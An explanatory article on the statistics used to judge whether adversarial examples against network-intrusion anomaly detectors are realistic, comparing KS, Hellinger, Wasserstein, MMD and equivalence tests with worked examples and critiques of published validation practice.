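# Whether distribution-matching tests validate adversarial examples against anomaly detectors

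## What has to be true for an adversarial example against an anomaly detector to be valid?

An anomaly detector scores each input for how unusual or suspicious it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Security teams use these detectors to watch network traffic for intrusions and screen files for malware. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the detector give the wrong answer. Researchers build them to find out how easily a detector fails, but the results mean little if no attacker could produce the altered inputs or if the altered attack no longer works. Many researchers therefore report a distribution-matching test, which statistically compares the altered samples with real ones, and treat a close match as evidence that the attack is realistic.

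Whether that inference holds depends on what a valid adversarial example has to be, and researchers use the word for several different things.

### How an anomaly detector works

Most of this research concerns network intrusion detection, where the detector does not score raw traffic. Software first computes features, numbers that summarise a packet or a flow (the packets that belong to one connection): how long the packets are, how many there are, how much time passes between them. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, described a detector of this kind that later attack studies took as a target. Its core is a set of autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder that has learned only from normal traffic rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score.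 For an input x with n features and a reconstruction y, the score is the root mean squared error:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n )

During training, the system records the highest score, m. After training, it raises an alarm whenever s ≥ βm, where β is a sensitivity setting of 1 or more. The full system has one more autoencoder, which combines the scores of the others.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives, which are alarms over harmless inputs, but increases missed attacks. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) varied Kitsune's threshold across its whole working range. Both error rates were almost constant in the middle of the range, but pushing either towards zero sharply increased the other. At a threshold of 20, the detector missed every attack in the data. Overall accuracy hardly changed at thresholds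 below 7, partly because most of the data was benign.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) uses a threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on benign training data, so about one benign training sample in twenty exceeds it. At that rate, a network that produced 100,000 benign samples a day would raise about 5,000 false alarms daily. The alarm rate therefore depends partly on the threshold the operator chooses, and an attack that scores below one threshold may score above a slightly lower one.

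Kitsune learns from normal data alone, but many systems called anomaly detectors do not. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) calls a neural network an "Anomaly Detector" even though it learns from flows already marked as benign or malicious. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) distinguishes misuse detectors, which learn classes of attack from labelled data, from anomaly detectors, which report only that an observation deviates enough from normal traffic. Mirsky and colleagues call Kitsune unsupervised because nobody labels the packets, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) defines learning from data that contains no anomalies as semi-supervised.

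Whether a detector is trained only on normal data matters for any argument from similarity. A normal-only detector scores how far an input departs from normal data, so there is at least some reason to expect an input that resembles normal data to score lower. A labelled classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the input resembles none of them. Mirsky and colleagues raised a related objection to classifiers in 2018, that nobody can collect every class of malicious traffic in advance.

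### Evasion and induced false alarms

An attacker may want a detector to miss a harmful input, which is called evasion, or to raise a false alarm on a harmless input altered to trigger it. Evasion has had most of the attention, but false alarms also do harm because analysts have to investigate them. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) altered harmless sensor messages and ran them through four classifiers trained on labelled data, which misclassified between 80.19% and 100% of them as attacks. In a simulation of a security team's alert queue, the false alarms raised the cumulative waiting time of genuine alerts over one day from 9.49 to 11.41 hours.

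One of the two aims is harder than the other. Clements and colleagues tried four attack algorithms on Kitsune in both directions. In one direction, all four succeeded every time, and the attack that changed the fewest features changed 1.21 on average. In the other, the success rates were 4%, 0%, 100% and 100%, and the lowest average was 8.74 features. Clements and colleagues classify the easier direction as evasion but describe its inputs as benign, so its figures more probably measure induced false alarms. That reading fits their explanation that the threshold lies much closer to the benign data than to the malicious data, which means a benign input needs a smaller change to cross it.

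### Feature space and problem space

In those experiments on Kitsune, Clements and colleagues separated the neural network from the rest of the system and changed its input numbers directly, without altering any packets. The numbers that a detector reads make up the feature space, and the real packets, files or signals from which software computes them make up the problem space. Clements and colleagues argued that an attacker who understood the feature extractor could craft traffic to match the changed inputs, but they conceded that the size of a change in the features does not translate directly into a change on the network.

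In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why it is hard to turn a feature vector into a real object. In most security settings, an attacker can't reverse the feature computation. Several objects may share one feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no object. An attacker who has found a promising vector must still find a real object whose features come close to it. Altering that object also tends to change other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

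Bunzel and Siwakoti show that an alteration can lose most of its effect when the traffic is saved to a file. They used an existing attack that alters only the time between packets, and in the computer's memory the altered traffic clearly shifted the detector's score. When they saved it as an ordinary packet file and read it back, the scores returned almost to those of the unaltered attack traffic. The file format needs timestamps that are in whole microseconds and move forward, which undid much of the alteration. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, are cautious about their own feature-only attacks, treating them as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as evidence that every altered vector corresponds to traffic someone could send.

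### Four claims in the word "valid"

Calling an adversarial example valid can mean that the sample could exist, that it still does its harm, that it changes the detector's output, or that it escapes the other monitors on the network. A sample can meet any one of these conditions and still fail another.

**Existence** requires an example's features to obey the rules of their domain. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a flow under TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, which needs a port number between 1 and 65535. Some features, such as the round-trip time, are also outside an attacker's control (same paper). Average packet length, maximum packet length and packet count have to stay consistent, so changing one requires changing the others (*PLAA*; You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Attacks borrowed from image recognition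 often ignore these rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes a popular one that adds 0.1 to features whose only possible values are 0 and 1.

A well-formed input may do nothing, so **harm** has to be checked separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai et al., 2021) contrasts malware with pictures. A picture with some recoloured pixels is still a picture, but a program may still run and do something different after an instruction to write a file is replaced with one to read it. The properties an attack has to keep also depend on its type. You et al. require a fast denial-of-service attack to keep a high traffic rate and a slow one to keep a low rate. Pierazzi et al. note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so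 in practice researchers have to define a set of behavioural tests and check that the altered program passes them. If the attack is meant to cause a false alarm, the altered input must instead remain harmless.

**A change in the detector's answer** is the easiest claim to check, because a researcher can run the detector before and after altering the input. Papers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate, but that rate applies to one detector at one threshold, and papers define success differently.

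An adversarial example must also **escape other monitors**, meaning everything else that inspects the traffic or the file. Bunzel and Siwakoti added a second detector that measures how much of the reconstruction error falls on the timing features, which are the ones their chosen attack changes. It flagged 38,947 of 39,058 altered samples and only 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. The set-up favoured the defence, because they designed the monitor knowing exactly which features the attack changes and assumed the attacker did not know about the monitor. Pierazzi and colleagues list two further hurdles: inspection by a human analyst, and cleaning steps, such as removing unused code, that can strip out an alteration.

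The literature does not consistently separate these claims. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls feature vectors "valid" if they pass a filter for protocol rules, which is a claim only about existence. Alatwi and Morisset's criteria for a valid example include both following formatting rules and preserving the function of the attack. In *SoK*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) use "validity" for compliance with the structure of the domain and "coherence" for compliance with the characteristics of a particular class of traffic, and they require both before they call an example realistic.

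### Similar to the attacks, or similar to normal traffic?

The result of a distribution-matching test also depends on the reference set, the data with which the researcher compares the altered samples. In Alatwi and Morisset's review, IDSGAN, a system that generates adversarial traffic, aims to keep a distribution similar to that of the original traffic, while two other generators, AIDAE and DOS-WGAN, imitate the distribution of normal traffic. Researchers offer similarity to the original attacks as evidence of functionality, reasoning that a sample that resembles the original attack should still work like it. They offer similarity to normal data as evidence of stealth. In an evasion attack, these two aims conflict wherever the original attacks differ from normal traffic.

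For an induced false alarm, the originals are normal data, so comparing the altered data with the originals is largely the same as comparing it with normal data. Ahsan and Liu compared altered but harmless messages with the originals using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The altered messages had a divergence of 0.62, while real attacks in the same data had divergences of only 0.015 to 0.020.

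Vitorino and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a flow from Slowloris, a denial-of-service attack that ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping each one alive for as long as possible with an occasional packet. In their example, the gaps between packets range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection after 30 seconds without a packet. They consider three altered versions of this flow.

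| Flow | Shortest gap | Longest gap | Change to each value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 20 s | 30 s | none | Connection stays open |
| First version | 22 s | 28 s | 2 s | Connection stays open |
| Second version | 18 s | 32 s | 2 s | Server closes the connection |
| Third version | 26 s | 24 s | 6 s | Cannot exist |

Any of the three, they note, might fool a model into classing the flow as benign. The third is impossible, since the shortest gap in a flow cannot exceed the longest. The other two are more instructive. On these two features the 22–28 flow and the 18–32 flow lie at exactly the same distance from the original, so a distance that treats increases and decreases alike cannot tell them apart. One still works, and Vitorino and colleagues class the other as harmless. (Strictly, the 18–32 flow holds its connection until the first gap of more than 30 seconds, so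 how much harm remains depends on when that gap comes.)

You and colleagues put the usual gap between packets in normal traffic at a few milliseconds to several hundred milliseconds, although the longest gap in their data was 120 seconds. The working 22–28 flow is close to the original attack and far from those usual values. If the attacker instead cut every gap to 200 milliseconds, the timing would look normal, but the flow would send 100 to 150 packets in the time the original took to send one. You and colleagues list a low rate among the things that Slowloris needs, so the changed flow would no longer be the same attack.

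Distribution-matching tests compare whole collections of samples, not single flows, so a collection can match its reference set overall even if some of its members fail as the 18–32 flow does. The question is whether a statistical match between altered samples and a reference set shows that the altered samples could exist, that they still do harm, that they change the detector's answer, or that they escape other monitors.

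## How do the similarity tests work, and what does each one measure?

Papers that compare altered samples with a reference set may report a distance, a two-sample test, or both. A distance measures how much the two sets differ. A two-sample test uses a distance to decide whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Because the same quantity often serves both purposes, it is easy to mistake a small distance for a passed test.

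### From a distance to a decision

A two-sample test starts by assuming that both samples come from the same distribution. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The researcher then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. Even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the statistic is rarely zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers choose a significance level beforehand and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) gives 0.05 and 0.01 as typical levels.

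A test at level 0.05 wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time when both samples come from the same distribution. The level does not limit how often the test fails to reject when the distributions differ. The probability of rejecting in that case is the test's power, which depends on the sample size and the kind of difference. Adversarial samples "pass" a similarity test when the test does not reject.

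For many statistics, the easiest way to get a p-value is a permutation test. If both samples come from one distribution, it makes no difference which sample a value belongs to, so shuffling the labels shows how large the statistic gets by chance. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, describe the steps:

1. Compute the statistic for the two real samples.
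2. Pool all the values, shuffle them into two new groups and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. At the 5% level, reject the null hypothesis if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

This works only if the samples are independent. Gao and colleagues point out that adversarial samples often are not, because an attacker may make several from one original. Each adversarial sample also depends on its original, which matters when the originals are the reference set.

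With a large sample, a test can reject even when the distance between two distributions is small, as an example from banking shows. Banks check whether their customers still resemble those used to build a credit model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which 50% of the original customers are men, compared with 50.5% of 100,000 later customers. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.005, but the p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects at any usual significance level. With 100 later customers, the same difference would be indistinguishable from chance.

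### Distances for one feature

The **KS statistic** (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) compares cumulative distribution curves. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of the first sample at or below x, and G(x) the same share of the second. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

It runs from 0 to 1. For large samples of sizes n and m, it has an approximate critical value at the 5% level, above which the researcher rejects:

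D₀.₀₅ ≈ 1.358 · √((n + m) / (nm))

The constant comes from Smirnov's 1939 formula for the probability of a gap this large when the two distributions are the same. The critical value is 0.192 with 100 values in each sample and 0.019 with 10,000. The formula assumes a continuous feature, so a permutation test is safer for features with many repeated values, such as 0/1 flags.

Several other distances use bins. The researcher divides a feature's range into intervals, or uses its categories, and calculates the share of each sample that falls into each bin. Let pᵢ be the first sample's share in bin i and qᵢ the second's.

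**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Du Pisanie and colleagues define the overlap between two distributions as the sum, across bins, of the smaller of their two shares. Total variation distance (TV) is 1 minus this overlap, so a TV of 0.2 means the distributions share 80% of their probability.

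**Hellinger distance** takes square roots before comparing the shares:

H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It also runs from 0 to 1, but the square roots give more weight to changes in rare bins. A bin that goes from 0% to 1% adds about 200 times as much to the sum as a bin that goes from 50% to 51%, although both add the same amount to total variation.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is infinite if the second sample has nothing in a bin that the first one uses. To avoid this, the Jensen-Shannon version compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

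JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.693. Some papers use logarithms to base 2, which makes the maximum 1, and some report the square root of the divergence. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports Jensen-Shannon figures that are consistently about 1.2 times its Hellinger distances. The square root in base 2 would give that ratio for small differences, so the paper's figure of 0.0212 probably corresponds to a base-2 divergence of about 0.0004.

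The **population stability index**, or PSI, is the banks' usual measure. It adds the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. The index is infinite if any bin is empty in one sample but not in the other.

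None of the binned formulas takes account of how far apart the bins are. **First-order Wasserstein distance** does. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For a single feature it equals the area between the cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance has no upper limit and uses the feature's units, so a distance of 5 could mean five bytes or five seconds. If two samples are the same size, one can compute it by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the gaps.

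### A worked example

If the reference set is A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the altered sample is B = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, then at x = 1 a fifth of A lies at or below x and none of B does, so the gap between their cumulative distribution curves is 0.2. The gap stays at 0.2 until x = 6, where both curves equal 1. The KS statistic is the largest gap, which is 0.2.

With one bin per value, the sets differ in only two bins. The value 1 has a share of 0.2 in A and 0 in B, and the value 6 has the reverse. Total variation is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and Hellinger distance is √(½ × (0.2 + 0.2)) = √0.2, or about 0.447. Wasserstein distance is the average gap when 1 is paired with 2, 2 with 3 and so on. Every gap is 1, so the distance is 1.

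If we replace B with C = {1, 2, 3, 4, 100}, four values match A and the fifth is 100 instead of 5.

| Measure | A and B = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | A and C = {1, 2, 3, 4, 100} |
|---|---|---|
| KS statistic | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hellinger | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| PSI, one bin per value | infinite | infinite |
| PSI, two bins (up to 3; 4 and over) | 0.162 | 0 |
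| Wasserstein | 1 | 19 |

Only Wasserstein distance rises, to 95/5 = 19, because one value in five has moved by 95, from 5 to 100. The other results reflect that a fifth of the sample moved, but not how far. PSI with two bins is exactly zero because 5 and 100 both fall in the upper bin.

An autoencoder trained on values between 1 and 5 would probably reconstruct 100 very badly and give it a high anomaly score, while a 6 might pass. But on this feature, the KS statistic, total variation, Hellinger distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence each have the same value whether the sample contains 6 or 100.

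A permutation test still passes the sample if it uses Wasserstein distance. The ten values of A and C can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. Whichever group contains the 100, the curves differ by 0.2 all the way from 5 to 100, so every split has a Wasserstein distance of at least 19. The observed distance is the smallest possible, so the p-value is 1. Although the distance shows a large change, the test does not detect it, because one extreme value among ten could have fallen into either group by chance.

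### Distances for many features

The tests so far compare marginal distributions, each of which describes a single feature. A detector uses many features at once, so its output depends on their joint distribution, which includes how they vary together. In *Analyzing the Quality of Synthetic Adversarial Cyberattacks*, Sabeel, Heydari and colleagues (2023) applied the KS test and Hellinger distance to generated attacks one feature at a time and then averaged the results. The average still contains no information about dependence between features.

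The binned distances can be extended to joint distributions by using one bin for each combination of intervals, but ten intervals on each of 20 features make 10²⁰ bins, nearly all of them empty.

Sabeel and colleagues addressed dependence with a **correlation similarity**. For each pair of features, they computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation in the real attacks, R, and in the adversarial ones, A, and scored the pair as

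similarity = 1 − |A − R| / 2

The score is 1 when the correlations agree and 0 only when one is +1 and the other is −1. This scale is generous, because two features that are perfectly correlated in real traffic and uncorrelated in the altered traffic still score 0.5. Sabeel and colleagues take averages above 80% as a sign of close resemblance, but at 80% the correlations differ by 0.4 on average. The score also measures only straight-line relationships between two features at a time.

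Wasserstein distance does extend to many features, with straight-line distance between whole feature vectors as the cost of moving, although the simple area formula no longer applies. **Energy distance** uses the same straight-line distances and is easier to compute. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the first distribution and Y and Y′ independent draws from the second:

E = 2·mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖

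If the distributions are the same, points are as far from the other sample as from their own, and the terms cancel. In the worked example, energy distance is 0.4 between A and B and 7.6 between A and C, a 19-fold increase that matches the increase in Wasserstein distance. Becker and colleagues warn that the data must be in a space where such distances are meaningful. For example, a feature measured in microseconds can dominate the distance over a packet count unless the researcher rescales both.

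### Maximum mean discrepancy

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) bases its test on **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD), a distance between two samples. Any function has an average over each sample, and MMD is the largest difference between those two averages across a given family of functions.

Several of the earlier distances fit the same description with a different family of functions. The KS statistic uses functions that are 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. Total variation uses all functions with values between 0 and 1. Wasserstein distance uses all functions whose slope never exceeds 1, including f(x) = x, so it grows without limit as a value moves away. For example, changing a 5 in A to 100 raises the average of f(x) = x by 19. The KS statistic and total variation can't grow this way because their functions stay between 0 and 1.

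In the kernel version, a similarity function called a kernel, k, determines the family. The squared distance then reduces to three averages:

MMD² = mean k(X, X′) + mean k(Y, Y′) − 2·mean k(X, Y)

In words, it is the average similarity within each sample minus twice the average similarity between them. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) writes as

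k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

Identical points have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between points grows. The bandwidth, γ, sets how fast it falls. Energy distance also belongs to this family, since it equals 2·MMD² for a particular kernel that has no bandwidth.

Researchers estimate MMD² in two ways. The biased estimate compares every point with every point, including itself, and is never negative. The unbiased estimate leaves out the self-comparisons and can fall below zero. Acharya and Zhang, who compared a malware classifier's outputs before and after an attack, report values such as −0.0000677. Negative values arise by chance when the true distance is very small, and they don't indicate a closer match than zero does.

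### What the kernel and bandwidth decide

Some kernels cannot detect certain differences between distributions. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two gives an MMD of zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails (more extreme values). With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but the result from a limited sample depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth.

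In the worked example, if A, B and C are treated as whole distributions, four of the five values cancel in each comparison. The biased estimate is then 0.08 × (1 − exp(−d²/γ²)), where d is the distance between the two remaining values. This distance is 5 for A and B and 95 for A and C.

| Bandwidth γ | MMD², A and B | MMD², A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0798 | 0.0800 |
| 5 | 0.0506 | 0.0800 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0476 |
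| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0007 |

At a bandwidth of 2, the values 6 and 100 both count as far away, so MMD barely separates a harmless-looking sample from one with a glaring outlier. At a bandwidth of 100, MMD is more than 200 times as large for the sample with the outlier, but the move from 1 to 6 has almost no effect on it. At a bandwidth of 1,000, both changes have less effect.

The most common rule for choosing a bandwidth, the median heuristic, would also give 2 here. It sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled data, which is 2 in both comparisons because a single extreme value hardly affects a median. Gretton and colleagues adopted the rule as a compromise between bandwidths near zero and very large ones, since their estimate of MMD approaches zero at both extremes (at the small end, provided no values repeat). *On the Decreasing Power* notes that no theory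 explains when the heuristic is a good choice.

A badly chosen bandwidth makes the MMD test miss more real differences, so more samples pass. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) ran a variant of the test with six bandwidths, on samples of 200 to 2,000. The smallest (0.1) and the largest (10) had noticeably less power than the rest. The rate of false rejections stayed near 5% for all six, so running the test on samples that really do match would not reveal a bad bandwidth. The median heuristic did about as well as the best fixed bandwidth in those experiments, but *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2022) found that small bandwidths worked better on some data and large ones on others. The choice of kernel also matters. On one set of simulated high-dimensional data in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), the Gaussian kernel had the most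 power and energy distance the least.

Some methods improve on choosing the kernel by a rule of thumb. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) selects the kernel that maximises estimated power on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest, because choosing and testing on the same data would invalidate the p-value. MMD-FUSE, described in *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), combines the results from many kernels into one statistic and applies a single permutation test to it. In an attack paper, a result such as "MMD = 0.01" is uninterpretable unless the paper also gives the kernel, the bandwidth and the scaling of the features.

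### Why a distance needs a baseline

Even with those details, a distance can't be interpreted without knowing how large it gets between two clean samples. MMD has no natural unit. Multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, even though the data haven't changed.

Chance variation can also be large. Gretton and colleagues drew 50 values from each of two identical Gaussian distributions, computed the unbiased MMD² and repeated this 2,000 times. The results ranged from roughly −0.04 to 0.1. When they drew 100 values from each of two distributions, one more than four times as wide as the other, the results ranged from roughly 0.05 to 0.4, so a value of 0.07 could have come from either experiment.

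A researcher can get a baseline by repeatedly drawing two separate clean samples, each as large as the samples in the adversarial comparison, and computing the distance between them. If the distance from adversarial to clean data is well within the range of these baseline distances, there is no evidence of a difference beyond chance. A distance far outside that range shows that the samples differ, even if the distance is small. The sample sizes have to match because chance differences shrink as samples grow. With 50 values in each sample, one clean comparison in twenty has a KS statistic above about 0.27.

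Du Pisanie and colleagues object that the rule-of-thumb cut-offs for PSI ignore sample size and the number of bins. They cite Yurdakul and Naranjo's result that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution when the population has not changed. Under this approximation, with ten bins, a fixed reference distribution and 100 new samples, PSI would exceed the 0.1 cut-off about a third of the time even if the population had not changed. With 10,000 new samples, a PSI of only 0.002 would be statistically significant.

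## Does passing a similarity test show that two distributions match?

Passing a two-sample test does not show that two distributions match, though researchers often conclude this about adversarial samples. Samples pass when the test does not reject, which means the data did not give enough evidence that the distributions differ. This can happen even when they do differ, if the samples are too small to reveal the difference or the test statistic ignores the property that differs.

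### Small samples pass easily

A researcher could pass a similarity test by testing fewer samples. Suppose the KS statistic for one feature is 0.5, meaning the two cumulative curves differ by 0.5 at their widest gap. With 10 values in each sample, the critical value at the 5% level is about 0.61, so the test does not reject (the exact p-value is 0.17). With 1,000 values in each, the critical value is about 0.06, and the same gap is overwhelming evidence that the distributions differ.

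Sample size also limits what a small observed gap can rule out. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds how much a sample's cumulative curve is likely to differ from that of the underlying distribution. For two samples of n independent values each, it implies with at least 95% confidence that the true gap is at most the observed gap plus 2.96/√n.

| Values in each sample | Critical value, 5% level | Result for a gap of 0.5 | Largest true gap still possible if the observed gap is 0 |
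|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | passes | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.19 | fails | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | fails | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | fails | 0.03 |

Although the bound is conservative, we would learn almost nothing about the underlying distributions from ten altered values that exactly matched ten real ones.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give two reasons why an ordinary test is unsuitable for showing that two distributions match. The test may fail to reject equality because it lacks power, and a large enough sample will eventually lead it to reject almost any claim of exact equality, because no model is exactly right. The second reason is especially relevant to adversarial examples. Because they were altered on purpose, exact equality is almost certainly false, so it is more useful to ask how large the difference is.

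### Tests that can support a match

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, θ, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is then that the distance D between the distributions is at least θ, and the alternative is that it is smaller:

H₀: D ≥ θ  against  H₁: D < θ

Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that the distributions are close, and the significance level limits how often the test rejects it when they are not close. Liu and Gandy trace the method to drug research, where researchers wanted to know whether a new, cheaper drug worked about as well as an existing one.

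The bound above gives a crude equivalence test for one feature. With a margin of 0.1, a researcher with 10,000 values in each sample could declare a match if the observed gap were below 0.07. With 1,000 values the gap would have to be below about 0.006, and with 100 even a gap of zero would not be enough. This test therefore rejects the small samples that the ordinary test passes.

Liu and Gandy used MMD to build equivalence tests for many features at once. Their more reliable test subtracts the observed MMD from the margin and declares equivalence only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which they estimate by resampling to account for sampling error in both data sets. Another version, which uses a normal approximation, had more power but could declare equivalence too often when the margin was small, which makes the claim of equivalence stricter.

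The hard part is choosing the margin. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test would reach a chosen power, such as an 80% chance of declaring equivalence if the distributions were identical. With less data, this margin is wider. It reflects what the data can establish, but a detector or an attack may be sensitive to much smaller differences. To base the margin on which differences matter, the researcher needs knowledge of the traffic and has to fix the margin before seeing the result.

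*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) describes a closeness test that also uses a margin, but its null hypothesis is that the distance is *at most* that margin. Such a test can show that two data sets are farther apart than the margin, but a failure to reject has the same weakness as an ordinary pass.

A researcher who keeps an ordinary test can at least use a positive control to check whether it would have caught a serious problem. The control is a sample with a known, important difference, the same size as the adversarial sample and put through the same test. For Slowloris, an attack that holds connections open by sending occasional packets, a suitable control would be real attack flows with some gaps lengthened until the server would close the connection. If the test usually passes these broken flows too, its pass for the adversarial flows is not evidence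 that they match real attack flows.

The control has to contain the kind of difference the researcher is worried about. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, reports that one MMD test performs poorly when high-dimensional distributions differ only in variance. This test might do well on a control with shifted averages and still miss a generator whose samples vary too little.

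### Averaging p-values across features

Sabeel and colleagues built a validation procedure that relies on a statistical test failing to reject the hypothesis that two distributions match. They used a generative neural network called CVAE-AN to produce three successive variants of each of five denial-of-service attacks from CICIDS2017, a public data set of network traffic with more than 80 features. They reasoned that a variant must differ enough from the original to evade a trained detector but stay statistically close enough to still work as an attack.

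The first checks were syntactic. Each value had to fall in a range similar to the real data's, each yes/no flag had to be 0 or 1, and a flow could not use two protocols at once. These checks are sensible and directly relevant to whether a flow could exist.

Next they ran a KS test on each feature and averaged the p-values as well as the statistics. Their rule was that if the p-value is 0.05 or more, "H0 is accepted". The results for the first variant of each attack, with the Hellinger and correlation averages, were:

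| Attack | Average KS statistic | Average p-value | Average Hellinger distance | Average correlation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowloris | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 86.1% |
| Slow HTTP test | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 78.8% |
| GoldenEye | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 76.5% |
| Hulk | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 84.7% |
| DDoS | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 80.6% |

All fifteen variants had an average p-value of at least 0.05. Sabeel and colleagues concluded that the adversarial data follow the same distribution as the real attacks, including GoldenEye.

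The average KS statistic of 0.52, however, indicates a very large gap between the distributions. A single feature could have both that statistic and the average p-value of 0.42 only if each sample contained about six flows. The paper gives no sample sizes, but CICIDS2017 contains thousands of Slowloris flows, so the averages more likely combine features that match with features that differ greatly.

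For example, suppose a data set has 100 features and large samples. The altered traffic reproduces 42 of the features exactly, so each has a KS statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1. The other 58 are badly wrong, each with a statistic of 0.9 and a p-value near 0.

- Average KS statistic: (42 × 0 + 58 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.52
- Average p-value: (42 × 1 + 58 × 0) / 100 = 0.42

These are the Slowloris figures. Under the published rule, the samples pass even though most of their features are wrong. For GoldenEye, five perfect features and 95 with a statistic of 0.63 would give 0.60 and 0.05, which would also pass.

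The averages don't determine exactly how many features match, but they do set a minimum for how many differ. A KS statistic cannot exceed 1, and in large samples it is near 0 for a matching feature, so an average of 0.52 means that at least about half the features differ.

A feature can have a p-value of 1 because it never varies, even if the generator is poor. *Extending Network Intrusion Detection with Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimization Techniques* (2024) found eight features that were zero in every record of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a sister data set with 80 attributes. If the altered traffic also had zeros there, those eight would bring the average p-value over 80 features to at least 0.10, twice the threshold, however badly the other 72 matched. Sabeel and colleagues selected features before their tests and may have removed constant ones, so this is only a possible explanation for their figures.

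Statisticians have valid ways to combine p-values. The simplest is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. In the invented case, it rejects. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) shows that some averages also work after a correction, such as multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72). For the ordinary average, *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes a rule that halves the rejection threshold, from 0.05 to 0.025, to allow for tests that depend on one another. These corrections all limit false rejections, but they do not make a high average evidence of a match. In the invented case, the ordinary average is 0.42, which is too high to reject.

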